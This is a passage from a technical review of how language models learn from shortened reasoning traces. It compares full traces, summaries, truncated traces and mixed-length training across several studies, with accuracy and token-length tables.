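Full traces gave the highest overall accuracy in all 14 comparisons. The table shows the results for the Qwen teacher in percent, together with two controls. To make the truncated traces, Griot and colleagues cut each raw trace to the token length of its Ministral-14B summary and kept the final answer.

| Student and method | Full trace | Llama-70B summary | Ministral-14B summary | Truncated trace | Answer only |
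|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, LoRA | 52.8 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 47.9 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, full | 53.2 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 48.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 65.7 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 41.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 71.5 | 66.5 | 65.2 | 59.6 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LoRA | 86.2 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 82.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, full | 86.6 | 83.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 55.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B, full | 81.5 | 76.9 | 75.4 | 76.9 | – |

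Training on the better of the two summaries instead of the full traces lowered scores by 2.2 to 5.0 points. The drop was larger with the gpt-oss teacher, at 3.6 to 8.3 points, even though the summarisers removed a smaller share of the text, presumably because its traces are terser and contain less that a student can do without.

Choosing a terser teacher may be another way to save tokens. The gpt-oss teacher's full traces are about half as long as the Qwen teacher's, yet every student did at least as well with them. With full fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 75.4% instead of 71.5%, gpt-oss-20B scored 84.4% instead of 81.5%, and Qwen3.5-9B stayed at 86.6%. No summary halved the training tokens without lowering accuracy. Summaries save more tokens, though, and the two sets of full traces came from different models, so length alone may not explain the result.

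### Truncated traces and bare answers

Truncated traces sometimes did as well as summaries of the same length in overall accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B scored slightly higher with truncated traces than with Ministral-14B's summaries. The results by subject, given here in percent for Qwen3.5-9B with LoRA, look very different.

| Target | Mathematics | Science | Medicine | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
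| Full trace | 94.3 | 94.5 | 75.5 | 84.8 |
| Llama-70B summary | 90.4 | 92.8 | 71.5 | 81.7 |
| Ministral-14B summary | 88.9 | 93.2 | 69.5 | 81.0 |
| Truncated trace | 61.2 | 93.8 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Answer only | 31.9 | 91.1 | 65.3 | 79.8 |

In mathematics, truncated traces were far worse than summaries. Full fine-tuning produced a similar gap, with 61.5% against 92.1% and 89.5%. A calculation cut off near its start rarely contains the numbers that lead to the answer, as in the cinema example. Outside mathematics, truncated traces did about as well as summaries, and in science even bare answers came within four points of the full trace. The student could evidently answer most of those questions from its earlier training. Mathematics is a small part of the overall score, so the failure there lowers it only slightly.

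Some of the overall comparisons also involve unequal numbers of updates to the student. Griot and colleagues trained the 8- and 9-billion-parameter students on truncated traces with eight GPUs, but on summaries with four. Each GPU adds eight packed sequences to every batch, so doubling the GPUs halves the number of updates from the same data. By this arithmetic, the truncated runs had about 70 updates and the Ministral-14B runs about 140. That may account for part of Llama-3.1-8B's 20-point deficit with LoRA. The other two students were trained with the same number of GPUs on both kinds of data. Truncated traces were one to two points worse than Ministral-14B's summaries at 0.8 billion parameters and 1.5 points better at 20 billion. The mathematics result also appears when the number of GPUs is the same, since gpt-oss-20B scored 45.3% in mathematics with truncated traces and 87.8% with Ministral-14B's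 summaries.

Cutting off the end is a harsh way to shorten a trace because it removes the conclusion first. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, got better results by keeping steps from the beginning and the end than by keeping the same number of steps from the beginning alone.

Training on the truncated targets also led to longer reasoning than training on Ministral-14B's summaries, even though the two sets of targets had almost the same number of tokens. The fully fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B wrote a median of 316 reasoning tokens after training on the truncated targets and 148 after training on the summaries. A student apparently learns when to stop from how its training texts end as well as from how long they are.

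Answer-only training failed for all three students under full fine-tuning. The two Qwen students kept writing until they reached the output limit on 99.9% of questions. Llama-3.1-8B stopped after about two tokens but answered only 18.1% of questions correctly. These figures are weak evidence about the value of reasoning in a target, because the answer-only sets are so small that one pass gives only about 20 to 50 updates, and the students were base models with no earlier training in answering questions. Griot and colleagues suspect that such models need a different setup to learn to answer directly. The LoRA runs are a fairer comparison, and in them answer-only training scored 6.7 to 13.8 points below training on full traces.

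### Training loss and fidelity

Training loss might help developers tell good targets from bad ones without testing a student, which would save a lot of work. Under the Qwen teacher, it ranked the reasoning targets correctly. For Qwen3.5-9B, the final loss was 0.314 on full traces, 0.422 on Llama-70B's summaries and 0.478 on Ministral-14B's, and accuracy fell in the same order.

For the other targets, lower loss did not consistently accompany higher accuracy. Answer-only training ended with a loss of 0.289, lower than any of the targets above, but had the worst accuracy. Truncated traces had a lower loss than Ministral-14B's summaries in all seven configurations, including the four in which the truncated traces gave lower accuracy. With gpt-oss as the teacher, the larger students reached a lower loss on summaries than on full traces but were less accurate when trained on summaries.

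The loss is an average over the target's tokens, so it depends on how predictable the text is. Long traces are repetitive. In the cinema trace, 88 appears twice before the final "Yes, 88", which makes that ending easy to predict. A truncated trace is also easy to predict, because the opening often restates the question. A summary leaves out the repetition, so each remaining token is harder to predict. A difference in loss between two kinds of target therefore reflects how predictable the texts are at least as much as what the student has learned from them.

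The better target couldn't be identified by fidelity either. In the audit of the Qwen teacher's data, gpt-oss-120B compared 283,260 summaries per summariser with their traces. It rated 98.1% of Llama-70B's summaries and 98.0% of Ministral-14B's as accurate, without counting the omission of redundant exploration as an error. The most common faults were missing key steps, mismatched answers and unsupported claims. Because so few summaries were faulty, summarising errors are unlikely to explain most of the accuracy gap. More likely, the students do worse without some of the material that the summarisers were allowed to omit.

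On GSM8K, the judge rated 99.7% of Llama-70B's summaries as accurate but only 85.8% as supporting the known answer. This is odd because every trace had reached that answer, so an accurate summary should normally support it. The answer check may have worked badly on that dataset.

### How far the trade-off holds

Griot and colleagues conclude that compression trades accuracy for efficiency. Qwen3.5-9B, fully fine-tuned on Llama-70B's summaries, kept 96% of the accuracy it reached when trained on full traces and generated about an eighth as many tokens at inference. Their efficiency measure, accuracy divided by thousands of output tokens, rose from 0.48 with full traces to 3.7 with summaries. This measure is useful only for comparing students that are accurate enough for the job, because a model can score high by writing very little. The answer-only Llama-3.1-8B scored 90 with 18.1% accuracy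 because it wrote about two tokens per question.

The questions limit how widely the conclusion applies. About 90% of the pool comes from two multiple-choice datasets, AQUA-RAT (algebra problems) and MedMCQA (medical exam questions). GSM8K, where the student has to produce a number, supplies 2.5% of the Qwen teacher's traces. On multiple-choice questions, a student can often choose the right option without a full derivation. The experiment provides little evidence about programming, proofs or competition mathematics, where a solution may depend on many steps and on recovering from errors.

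All runs also lasted one epoch, a single pass through the training examples, so the students trained on summaries saw as many examples as the others but far fewer tokens. On the Qwen teacher's data, six to eight epochs on summaries would use as many tokens as one epoch on full traces. Griot and colleagues did not test using those extra tokens to train for more epochs or to summarise more questions.

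Extra epochs can make a large difference. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo3 on full traces with a fixed number of updates. One epoch on 51,200 traces gave an average accuracy of 17% on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, while 32 epochs on 1,600 traces gave 39%. The single-epoch model finished 24% of its outputs, and models trained for 32 epochs finished about 89%. More epochs might therefore help models trained on full traces as much as models trained on summaries, and it isn't clear whether the gap between them would grow or shrink.

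The limit on output length favours students trained on summaries. Griot and colleagues stopped every output at 8,192 tokens, and students trained on full traces reached that limit on 0.6% to 15.4% of questions. Llama-3.1-8B reached it most often. With the Qwen teacher and LoRA training, this student scored higher in mathematics when trained on Llama-70B's summaries (58.1%) than on full traces (45.8%). The gpt-oss teacher's shorter traces led to fewer unfinished outputs, and the student then scored lower with summaries (63.2%) than with full traces (69.0%). A higher limit would probably widen the gaps in both accuracy and length in most cases.

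Tighter token limits don't always favour short targets. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared students of a short-trace teacher and a long-trace teacher on 15 reasoning tasks. With limits of 128 to 512 tokens, the short-trace teacher's students did better at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, but at 0.5 billion the long-trace teacher's student did better under every limit.

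A student trained on summaries can also fail to stop generating. When Griot and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B on Llama-70B's summaries of the Qwen teacher's traces, the student wrote short answers to most questions but reached the length limit on 23.1% of them. LoRA training on the same data didn't have this effect.

Full traces aren't always better. *MI-Distillation* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that small students can learn less from long traces than from concise rationales, and the same has happened in training agents. In Griot and colleagues' data, the smallest student did lose the least from summaries with the Qwen teacher and LoRA (2.2 points), but it lost nearly six points with the gpt-oss teacher.

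### A better summariser or a milder one?

Llama-70B's summaries gave higher accuracy than Ministral-14B's in 11 of the 14 comparisons. For Qwen3.5-9B the advantage was 1.3 to 1.7 points. Most of the other differences were under a point and may be due to chance, since each configuration was run only once. Griot and colleagues suggest that the larger model may write better summaries, but note that it also compresses less. With the Qwen teacher, its summaries gave students 38% more training tokens and, because batches were packed to equal size, about 38% more updates.

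The two summarisers can be roughly compared across teachers, because Ministral-14B cut the gpt-oss traces to 0.147 of their length and Llama-70B cut the Qwen traces to 0.142. With full fine-tuning, these Ministral-14B summaries gave 81.7% for Qwen3.5-9B, 76.7% for gpt-oss-20B and 67.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama-70B summaries gave 83.4%, 76.9% and 66.5%. Only Qwen3.5-9B did clearly better with the stronger summariser, Llama-70B.

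Despite their equal ratios, the two sets of summaries differ in length, averaging 554 and 1,008 characters. Llama-70B's summaries of the gpt-oss traces are a fifth shorter than its summaries of the Qwen traces, yet Qwen3.5-9B scored nearly the same with both, at 83.0% and 83.4%. For this student, the choice of summariser may matter more than a moderate change in length. However, both comparisons are confounded by a change of teacher.

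To separate the two explanations, a test would have to match the actual lengths of the summaries and the number of updates. Asking both summarisers for the same length would not be enough. In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini to halve the same traces while keeping every step, but Gemini kept 76% of the text and GPT-4o-mini kept 60%.

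### Summaries at three lengths

In *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (November 2026), Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita varied the length of summaries from a single summariser. They trained Qwen3-8B to sort financial headlines into 35 event types. The teacher, Qwen3-32B, supplied 200,000 labels with traces that averaged only 474 tokens, then condensed those traces itself.

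The prompt set target lengths of 25%, 50% and 75% of the trace and included a warning that longer output would be cut off. The summaries averaged 25%, 43% and 58% of the trace's length, or 110, 196 and 273 tokens. The 75% condition therefore tests summaries closer to 60% of the trace's length.

The loss for each example is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{label}} + (1-\lambda)\,\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{trace}}$$

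where each bar marks an average over that part's own tokens, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the label. A long trace can't outweigh the label here, as it can when every token counts equally. Shortening the trace therefore leaves the balance between label and reasoning unchanged.

Ashkboos and colleagues measured two kinds of accuracy. For generated accuracy, a program reads the label from the student's output. For ranked accuracy, they computed the probability of each of the 35 labels directly after the prompt and checked whether the correct one came first. They used the same probabilities to measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its results. One of their measures is the Brier score,

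$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{35}(p_{ik} - o_{ik})^2$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability of label $k$ for headline $i$, and $o_{ik}$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. A model that gives the right label 0.8 and one wrong label 0.2 scores 0.08 on that headline. If it reverses the two, it scores 1.28. Lower is better.

The table shows one of the two configurations tested with summaries, with $\lambda = 0.7$. Each figure is an average over three runs, and accuracies are in percent. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required format.

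| Training target | Generated accuracy | Ranked accuracy | Brier score | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.3 | 52.6 | 0.860 | 84.3 |
| Label only | 80.6 | 83.3 | 0.254 | 84.5 |
| Summary, 25% requested | 79.9 | 76.9 | 0.353 | 82.9 |
| Summary, 50% requested | 76.6 | 75.1 | 0.375 | 82.8 |
| Summary, 75% requested | 71.4 | 73.6 | 0.393 | 82.6 |
| Full trace | 80.1 | 72.2 | 0.413 | 85.0 |

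Training on labels alone gave the best calibration and ranked accuracy, and training on shorter summaries came closer to those results than training on longer ones. The test setup favours this outcome. Ashkboos and colleagues switched off the student's thinking mode for every test and scored the labels straight after the prompt, but students trained on traces or summaries had learned to reason before giving the label. Shorter summaries reduce this mismatch between training and testing. The scores don't show how well calibrated these students would be if they reasoned first.

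Another of their runs supports this reading. With $\lambda = 1$, only the label counts towards the loss, but the trace still comes before it in the training text. Ranked accuracy fell to 56.7%, compared with 83.3% for label-only training with the same settings. The student had presumably learned to take the label from the trace, and the test did not include the trace. Sun and colleagues' model similarly learned to find answers in its rationales.

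Generated accuracy drops as the summaries get longer, to 71.4%, which is lower than with no training, and then recovers to 80.1% with the full trace. The second configuration has the same dip, down to 70.3%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Ranked accuracy does not dip, so the problem may be how these students write their output, for instance a label that the program can't read, rather than their ability to tell the events apart.

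Models trained on summaries scored about two points lower on IFEval than models trained on full traces in both configurations. The ranges across repeated runs overlap, so this is at most weak evidence that training on summaries harms instruction following. Scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which test general knowledge and science, barely changed with summary length.

Label-only training worked here, although answer-only training collapsed in Griot and colleagues' experiment. Ashkboos and colleagues began with a model that could already answer questions, gave it 781 updates and searched 432 training runs for good settings. The task also differs. Recognising the event in a headline probably takes little more than one step, so a trace contains few intermediate results for the student to learn from, and a summary contains even fewer.

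## Cutting, rewriting and mixing traces

In the experiments above, the student trained only on a summary of each trace. Developers can also train on both a long and a short version of the same reasoning, or shorten a trace by deleting parts of it. Some of these methods make the trained model's output shorter, while others only make training cheaper.

### Training on both lengths

*C3oT* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trains the student on two versions of each rationale. GPT-4 receives a question with its rationale and answer, and cuts the rationale down to the key information. The student's target is the original rationale when the prompt opens with an instruction to reason in detail, and the short version when the instruction is to reason as briefly as possible. In use, the student always gets the instruction to be brief.

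The students were LLaMA-2-Chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The original rationales came with the datasets. They were written for human readers, so they were far shorter than a reasoning model's traces. GSM8K and MathQA are mathematics datasets, and ECQA and StrategyQA test everyday knowledge. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter student's accuracy in percent. The last column compares the length of its reasoning on GSM8K with that of the student trained only on long rationales.

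| Training set | GSM8K | MathQA | ECQA | StrategyQA | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long only | 37.4 | 51.5 | 64.0 | 69.7 | 1 |
| Short only | 31.0 | 46.2 | 61.9 | 67.6 | 0.41 |
| Both, without instructions | 34.5 | 48.1 | 66.9 | 70.0 | 0.64 |
| Both, with instructions (C3oT) | 36.9 | 50.4 | 69.4 | 72.4 | 0.43 |

On GSM8K, the C3oT student reasons about as briefly as the student trained only on short rationales but scores almost six points higher. Training on short rationales shortens the reasoning, and adding the long ones to the training set recovers most of the lost accuracy. Without the instructions, accuracy is lower on every dataset and the reasoning on GSM8K is about 50% longer.

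Some of C3oT's gain may come from extra training. Every student trained for two epochs, but the C3oT set has twice as many examples, so its students received twice as many updates. This could help explain why C3oT beat long rationales by more than five points on ECQA, where short rationales alone did worse than long ones.

How much the long version helps also depends on what the short one keeps. When Kang and colleagues made GPT-4 cut more of each GSM8K rationale, C3oT's accuracy fell steadily. At the highest compression, the short texts were no longer grammatical, and C3oT did about as well as training on short texts alone.

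Matching each rationale's length to its question worked better than compressing all rationales equally. Kang and colleagues trained students on most of the questions at the highest level of compression and tested them on the rest. If a student answered one of these held-out questions correctly in at least one of three attempts, the researchers kept its compressed rationale for the final training set. Otherwise, they tried the question again with a longer rationale. The resulting 7-billion-parameter student scored 40.9% on GSM8K, compared with 37.4% for one trained on long rationales, and its reasoning was 29% as long.

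### Keeping the structure of the trace

*Long-Short Chain-of-Thought Mixture Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to the much longer traces of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its method, LS-Mixture, starts from s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 difficult questions with such traces. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct shortens each trace, with instructions to keep the order of steps, the checks and any attempts at a different approach. Based on the reported averages, the rewritten examples, including the question and answer, are about a sixth as long as the originals.

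Yu and colleagues trained the student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on both versions, again with an instruction for each length. They used fewer epochs so that it processed as many examples as a student trained only on long traces, which removes the imbalance in C3oT. At inference, they asked for an "appropriate" amount of thinking, between detailed and brief, though this instruction was not in the training data.

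The tests were MATH500 (500 competition problems), AIME24 (30 harder ones) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). Accuracy is in percent, and output length is apparently in characters.

| Training set | Instruction in use | MATH500 | AIME24 | GPQA | Output length on AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long only | – | 92.4 | 53.3 | 59.1 | 53,456 |
| Short only | – | 82.6 | 16.7 | 49.0 | 6,646 |
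| Mixture | Brief | 81.0 | 20.0 | 52.0 | 4,490 |
| Mixture | Detailed | 92.6 | 56.7 | 62.1 | 53,107 |
| Mixture | In between | 94.6 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 40,251 |
| Mixture with freely compressed traces | In between | 85.4 | 33.3 | 53.5 | 5,876 |

Across the three tests, training on the mixture reduced output length by 48% compared with training on long traces alone. The gains in accuracy are less certain, since 6.7 points on AIME24 is only two of its 30 questions. The harm from training only on short traces is much clearer, since it lowered the AIME24 score by 11 questions.

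Unlike in C3oT, the long traces did little for the student's short reasoning. When told to be brief, the student trained on the mixture did about as well as one that had never trained on a long trace, and it did better only when it could write more. The results probably differ because the problems do. A GSM8K solution takes a few lines, and a student that has learned the steps can do some of them without writing them down, but an AIME problem may depend on too many intermediate results for that, sometimes dozens.

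The last row of the table shows a test of the rewriting instructions. Yu and colleagues replaced the structure-preserving rewrites with ones made using a prompt that asks only for the key information, almost identical to C3oT's. The student trained on these and the original long traces was less accurate on all three tests than one trained on the long traces alone, so adding the originals doesn't make up for poor short versions. On AIME24, this student also wrote very little under the in-between instruction, which may explain much of its low score there.

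### A compressor that selects tokens

A language model asked to shorten a text may rephrase it or invent content. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Large Language Reasoning Models via Extreme-Ratio Chain-of-Thought Compression*, avoid this with Extra-CoT, in which a trained compressor only chooses what to keep. To train it, they split about 30,000 mathematical traces into words, treated each formula as one unit and had GPT-4o list the units worth keeping. The compressor learned to predict these choices from the question and the trace. For a compression ratio $\gamma$ and a trace of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $\lfloor \gamma n \rfloor$ tokens it scores highest, in their original order.

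The student, Qwen3-1.7B, could already reason at length, so the aim was to shorten its reasoning. It trained on 12,000 examples at each of five compression ratios from 0.2 to 1, with the ratio marked in the prompt. In another 10,000 examples, it had to choose the ratio itself. Tang and colleagues report that training only at 0.2 would make performance collapse, so the longer versions matter here too.

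The researchers then trained the student with reinforcement learning. For each question, they found the lowest ratio such that the student answered correctly at that ratio and every higher one. They rewarded correct answers, with a bonus if the student chose a ratio below this threshold, and penalised wrong answers more heavily if it had chosen too low a ratio. The table compares the results with those of TokenSkip, an earlier method that here uses a general-purpose compressor.

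| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K tokens | MATH500 accuracy (%) | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.8 | 873 | 64.2 | 1,675 |
| TokenSkip, ratio 0.2 | 59.1 | 273 | 23.4 | 660 |
| Extra-CoT, ratio 0.6 | 85.5 | 641 | 59.6 | 1,304 |
| Extra-CoT, ratio 0.2 | 80.2 | 303 | 47.8 | 481 |
| Extra-CoT after reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 210 | 64.8 | 452 |

Tang and colleagues' main reported result for MATH500 is 73% fewer tokens with 0.6 points more accuracy, but it depends on the reinforcement learning. At the lowest ratio, fine-tuning on compressed traces cut tokens by 71% and lowered accuracy by 16 points. Reinforcement learning then recovered the accuracy at about the same length.

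The comparison with TokenSkip is a cleaner test of how the quality of the compressed text affects the student, because both students trained on the same range of ratios. TokenSkip's compressor often cuts into formulas, and its student scored 24 points lower than Extra-CoT's on MATH500 at the lowest ratio. When prompted for full-length reasoning, TokenSkip's student scored 54.4% and Extra-CoT's scored 64.0%, so bad short targets can evidently harm a student's long reasoning as well.

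These experiments limited the context to 4,096 tokens, which penalises long reasoning. With a 16,000-token context and a different student, Pangu-Embedded-7B, a ratio of 0.8 raised MATH500 accuracy from 77.2% to 79.4%, but a ratio of 0.2 lowered it to 66.0%.

### Deleting the middle or the end

The cheapest way to shorten a trace is to delete a fixed part of it. Jia, Reisizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *EPiC*, split each trace into steps at its blank lines and keep only the beginning and end. From $n$ steps, they keep the set

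$$\Omega = \{1, \dots, \lfloor \tau n/2 \rfloor\} \cup \{n - \lfloor \tau n/2 \rfloor + 1, \dots, n\}$$

where $\tau$ is the share to retain. With $\tau = 0.5$ and 100 steps, the student trains on steps 1–25 and 76–100. The reasoning is that a trace usually begins by working out what the problem asks and ends by settling on a solution, while the middle contains exploration that often leads nowhere.

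The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct after training on DeepSeek-R1's traces for 93,000 mathematics problems. Each shortened version keeps half of the trace.

| Part of the trace | MATH500 (%) | AIME24 (%) | GPQA (%) | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 82.6 | 3.3 | 34.9 | – |
| All | 90.2 | 46.7 | 38.4 | 51.9 |
| Both ends (EPiC) | 90.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 34.0 |
| First half | 89.6 | 33.3 | 40.4 | 34.2 |
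| Last half | 84.6 | 33.3 | 43.9 | 32.0 |
| Random steps | 88.0 | 33.3 | 36.4 | 32.4 |
| TokenSkip | 81.0 | 23.3 | 31.3 | 30.0 |

EPiC cut training time by about a third without lowering accuracy on MATH500, although the student answered two fewer questions correctly on AIME24. It barely shortened the student's output, which averaged 3,109 tokens on MATH500, compared with 3,214 after training on full traces. The student apparently learned to reason at full length from incomplete examples, so EPiC does little to reduce the cost of running the trained model.

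Another test suggests that the content of the middle of a trace has little effect on the student's accuracy. Jia and colleagues replaced the middle half of each trace with random sentences from Wikipedia, keeping only words such as "wait" that signal a change of direction. A student trained on these traces still scored 89.4% on MATH500. Replacing the beginning or the end lowered accuracy more.

Milder cuts can even improve slightly on full traces. When Hwang and colleagues removed about 20% of the tokens from the middle of the traces, average accuracy on the same three tests rose from 59.0% to 60.0% for a student with 4 billion parameters, from 65.8% to 67.5% at 8 billion and from 73.5% to 75.2% at 32 billion. For the two smaller students, keeping only the beginning or only the end was worse than using the full trace.

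Sequence truncation is simpler still. Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling the Essence*, joined each prompt, trace and answer into one sequence and trained only on the first part. Their loss also includes the teacher's probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}}$$

The hard loss is the usual next-token prediction loss. The soft loss measures how far the student's probabilities for all possible next tokens are from the teacher's, so each position carries more information than in ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5.

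Qwen3 students with 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained on five datasets of sequences under 4,000 tokens. On AIME24 and AIME25, training on the first half of each sequence gave on average 91% of the accuracy reached with full sequences, ranging from 75% to 99%. This average somewhat overstates the method's effect, because it includes accuracy the students had before training. Training on only the second half gave much lower accuracy. Truncation roughly halved training time, and in one setting it cut peak memory from 68.2 to 36.6 GiB.

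In a sample of traces, the first correct derivation of the answer tended to appear near the middle. The rest is mostly checking and repetition, so the first half often contains a nearly complete solution. Griot and colleagues' truncated traces, which failed in mathematics, kept less than a tenth of the original.

The text that follows a cut probably matters too. In Chen and colleagues' data, the sequence ends at the cut, so the student never trains on an answer that follows unfinished reasoning. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) tested cuts that are followed by an action. Its student operates websites and writes a block of reasoning before each action. It completed 41.5% of tasks with full blocks, which averaged 1,011 characters, and 33.6% without any reasoning. Cut blocks did worse than no reasoning, with 31.0% at 500 characters and 26.8% at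 250. The student may have learned to stop reasoning mid-thought and act.

### Do small students need shorter traces?

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) argue that students with up to about 3 billion parameters learn more from short reasoning than from long reasoning. They trained ten students for two epochs on solutions to as many as 7,500 mathematics problems. The long solutions came from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and the short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics tests.

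| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 |

In both model families, short solutions work better for smaller models and long solutions for larger ones, with the switch somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters. This shared pattern is better evidence than any single gap. Some of the gaps depend on very few questions. For Qwen2.5-3B, two AIME problems account for 1.3 points of the 3.1-point gap.

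Models trained on a mixture of long and short solutions scored higher than models trained on either kind alone. With one long solution for every four short ones, Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9% and Llama-3.2-3B scored 35.1%. The Qwen model trained on the mixture wrote 1,249 tokens on average, compared with 3,385 when trained only on long solutions and 576 when trained only on short ones.

The experiment doesn't isolate length, because the short solutions come from a different teacher and are not summaries of the long ones. That teacher is a Qwen model, like the students, and may write more as they do. Li and colleagues suspect that small students learn best from text similar to their own. They also found a smaller gap for a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, so knowledge of the subject matters as well as size.

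Li and colleagues may have widened the gap by having the models always choose the most probable next token during testing, which tends to make models that write long traces repeat themselves. Small models are prone to repetition anyway. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), repetition accounted for over 60% of the wrong answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on long DeepSeek traces.

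The amount of training data also changes the result. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine students on 8,000 to 220,000 of DeepSeek-R1's traces and avoided the most-probable-token setting. After 8,000 traces, Gemma-3-1B fell to about a quarter of its original accuracy, and even Qwen2.5-14B dropped from 50% to 45%. The larger students recovered with more data. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its original accuracy after 16,000 traces, and Qwen2.5-1.5B was slightly above its own after 32,000. The smallest students never recovered, and after 220,000 traces Qwen2.5-0.5B had gone from 14% to 11% and Gemma-3-1B from 24% to 15%.

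Luo and colleagues think that student models copy the style of long reasoning before they learn to use it. After training on 8,000 traces, the share of Qwen outputs that reconsidered an earlier step rose from under 5% to about 75%, and these outputs were about 2,000 tokens longer. Each extra step can introduce a mistake. On arithmetic problems that require no outside knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 30% while its outputs grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens.

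This explains why 7,500 long solutions might be too few for a small student. It doesn't show that long traces eventually beat short ones, because Luo and colleagues compared each student with its own starting point, not with a student trained on short solutions. Griot and colleagues compared training on full traces with training on summaries of the same traces, using many more examples. Students trained on full traces did better even at 0.8 billion parameters, though mostly on multiple-choice questions.

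More distinct traces may not be necessary if the student trains repeatedly on the ones it has, as in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiment. Li and colleagues' two epochs may have been too little training. But the student in the repetition experiment had 7 billion parameters, a size at which long solutions already worked better.

In *DRP*, Jiang, Li and Ferraro (2025) tried to fit the target to the student by editing the student's own traces. GPT-4o divides each trace into steps, then keeps, deletes, rewrites or merges them and restores the student's tone. The students had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. After training on the edited traces, the 1.5-billion-parameter student rose from 70.7% to 83.4% on GSM8K with half as many tokens, and from 80.4% to 82.0% on MATH500 with 35% fewer tokens. CoT-Valve, which fine-tunes on progressively shorter chains, reduced the same student's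 tokens on GSM8K almost as much but left its accuracy at 70.4%, so shorter targets alone don't explain DRP's gain in accuracy.

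## The teacher's own closing explanation as the target

A reasoning model usually writes a short worked answer after its trace, so a developer who collects traces already has a condensed version of each one. For the cinema problem, this closing text might read, "There are 14 × 9 = 126 seats. Since 38 are empty, 88 are full." Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Internalization Fails*, call such text post-think. The name is easily confused with post-thinking, in which an explanation follows the answer, whereas closing text normally explains first and then gives the answer.

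The table shows average token lengths for the five datasets that Chen and colleagues used in their truncation experiments. DeepSeek-R1 generated the first four and QwQ-32B-Preview the last.

| Dataset | Trace | Closing text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts | 1,910 | 469 | 0.25 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 1,657 | 386 | 0.23 |
| Synthetic-1 | 1,403 | 349 | 0.25 |
| Nemotron | 2,073 | 275 | 0.13 |
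| Sky-T1 | 1,632 | 504 | 0.31 |

These ratios are close to those of Llama-70B's summaries in Griot and colleagues' experiment. They would probably be lower for harder problems, many of which Chen and colleagues' length limit excludes. The closing text also resembles a summary in content. GPT-5.1 checked 100 examples from each of two datasets and found that the trace already contained everything of substance in the closing text in 89 examples from OpenThoughts and 93 from Bespoke-Stratos. Most exceptions were open-ended questions about science or programming. The final answers in the trace and the closing text agreed in all but one of the 200 examples.

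The teacher's closing explanation differs from a summary mainly in how it is produced. A summary comes from a second model instructed to condense the teacher's reasoning, while the teacher writes its explanation for the person who asked the question, with its whole trace in context. The explanation tends to present the route that worked and omit the failed attempts. It may also skip steps that a student would need, or leave out an influence on the answer that is visible in the trace. Using the explanation takes no extra compute, whereas summaries require running a second model.

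### Cutting the student's reasoning short

Heddaya and colleagues compared training on the teacher's closing text with other ways to shorten a student's reasoning on competition mathematics. The teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, generated traces for problems from NuminaMath 1.5, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B. One approach trained the student normally and cut off its reasoning after the first $k$ tokens at inference. Another shortened the teacher's traces step by step during training. The researchers also trained students directly on short targets, including generic summaries and the teacher's closing text. They measured accuracy against the total number of tokens generated, including any text the student writes after its reasoning.

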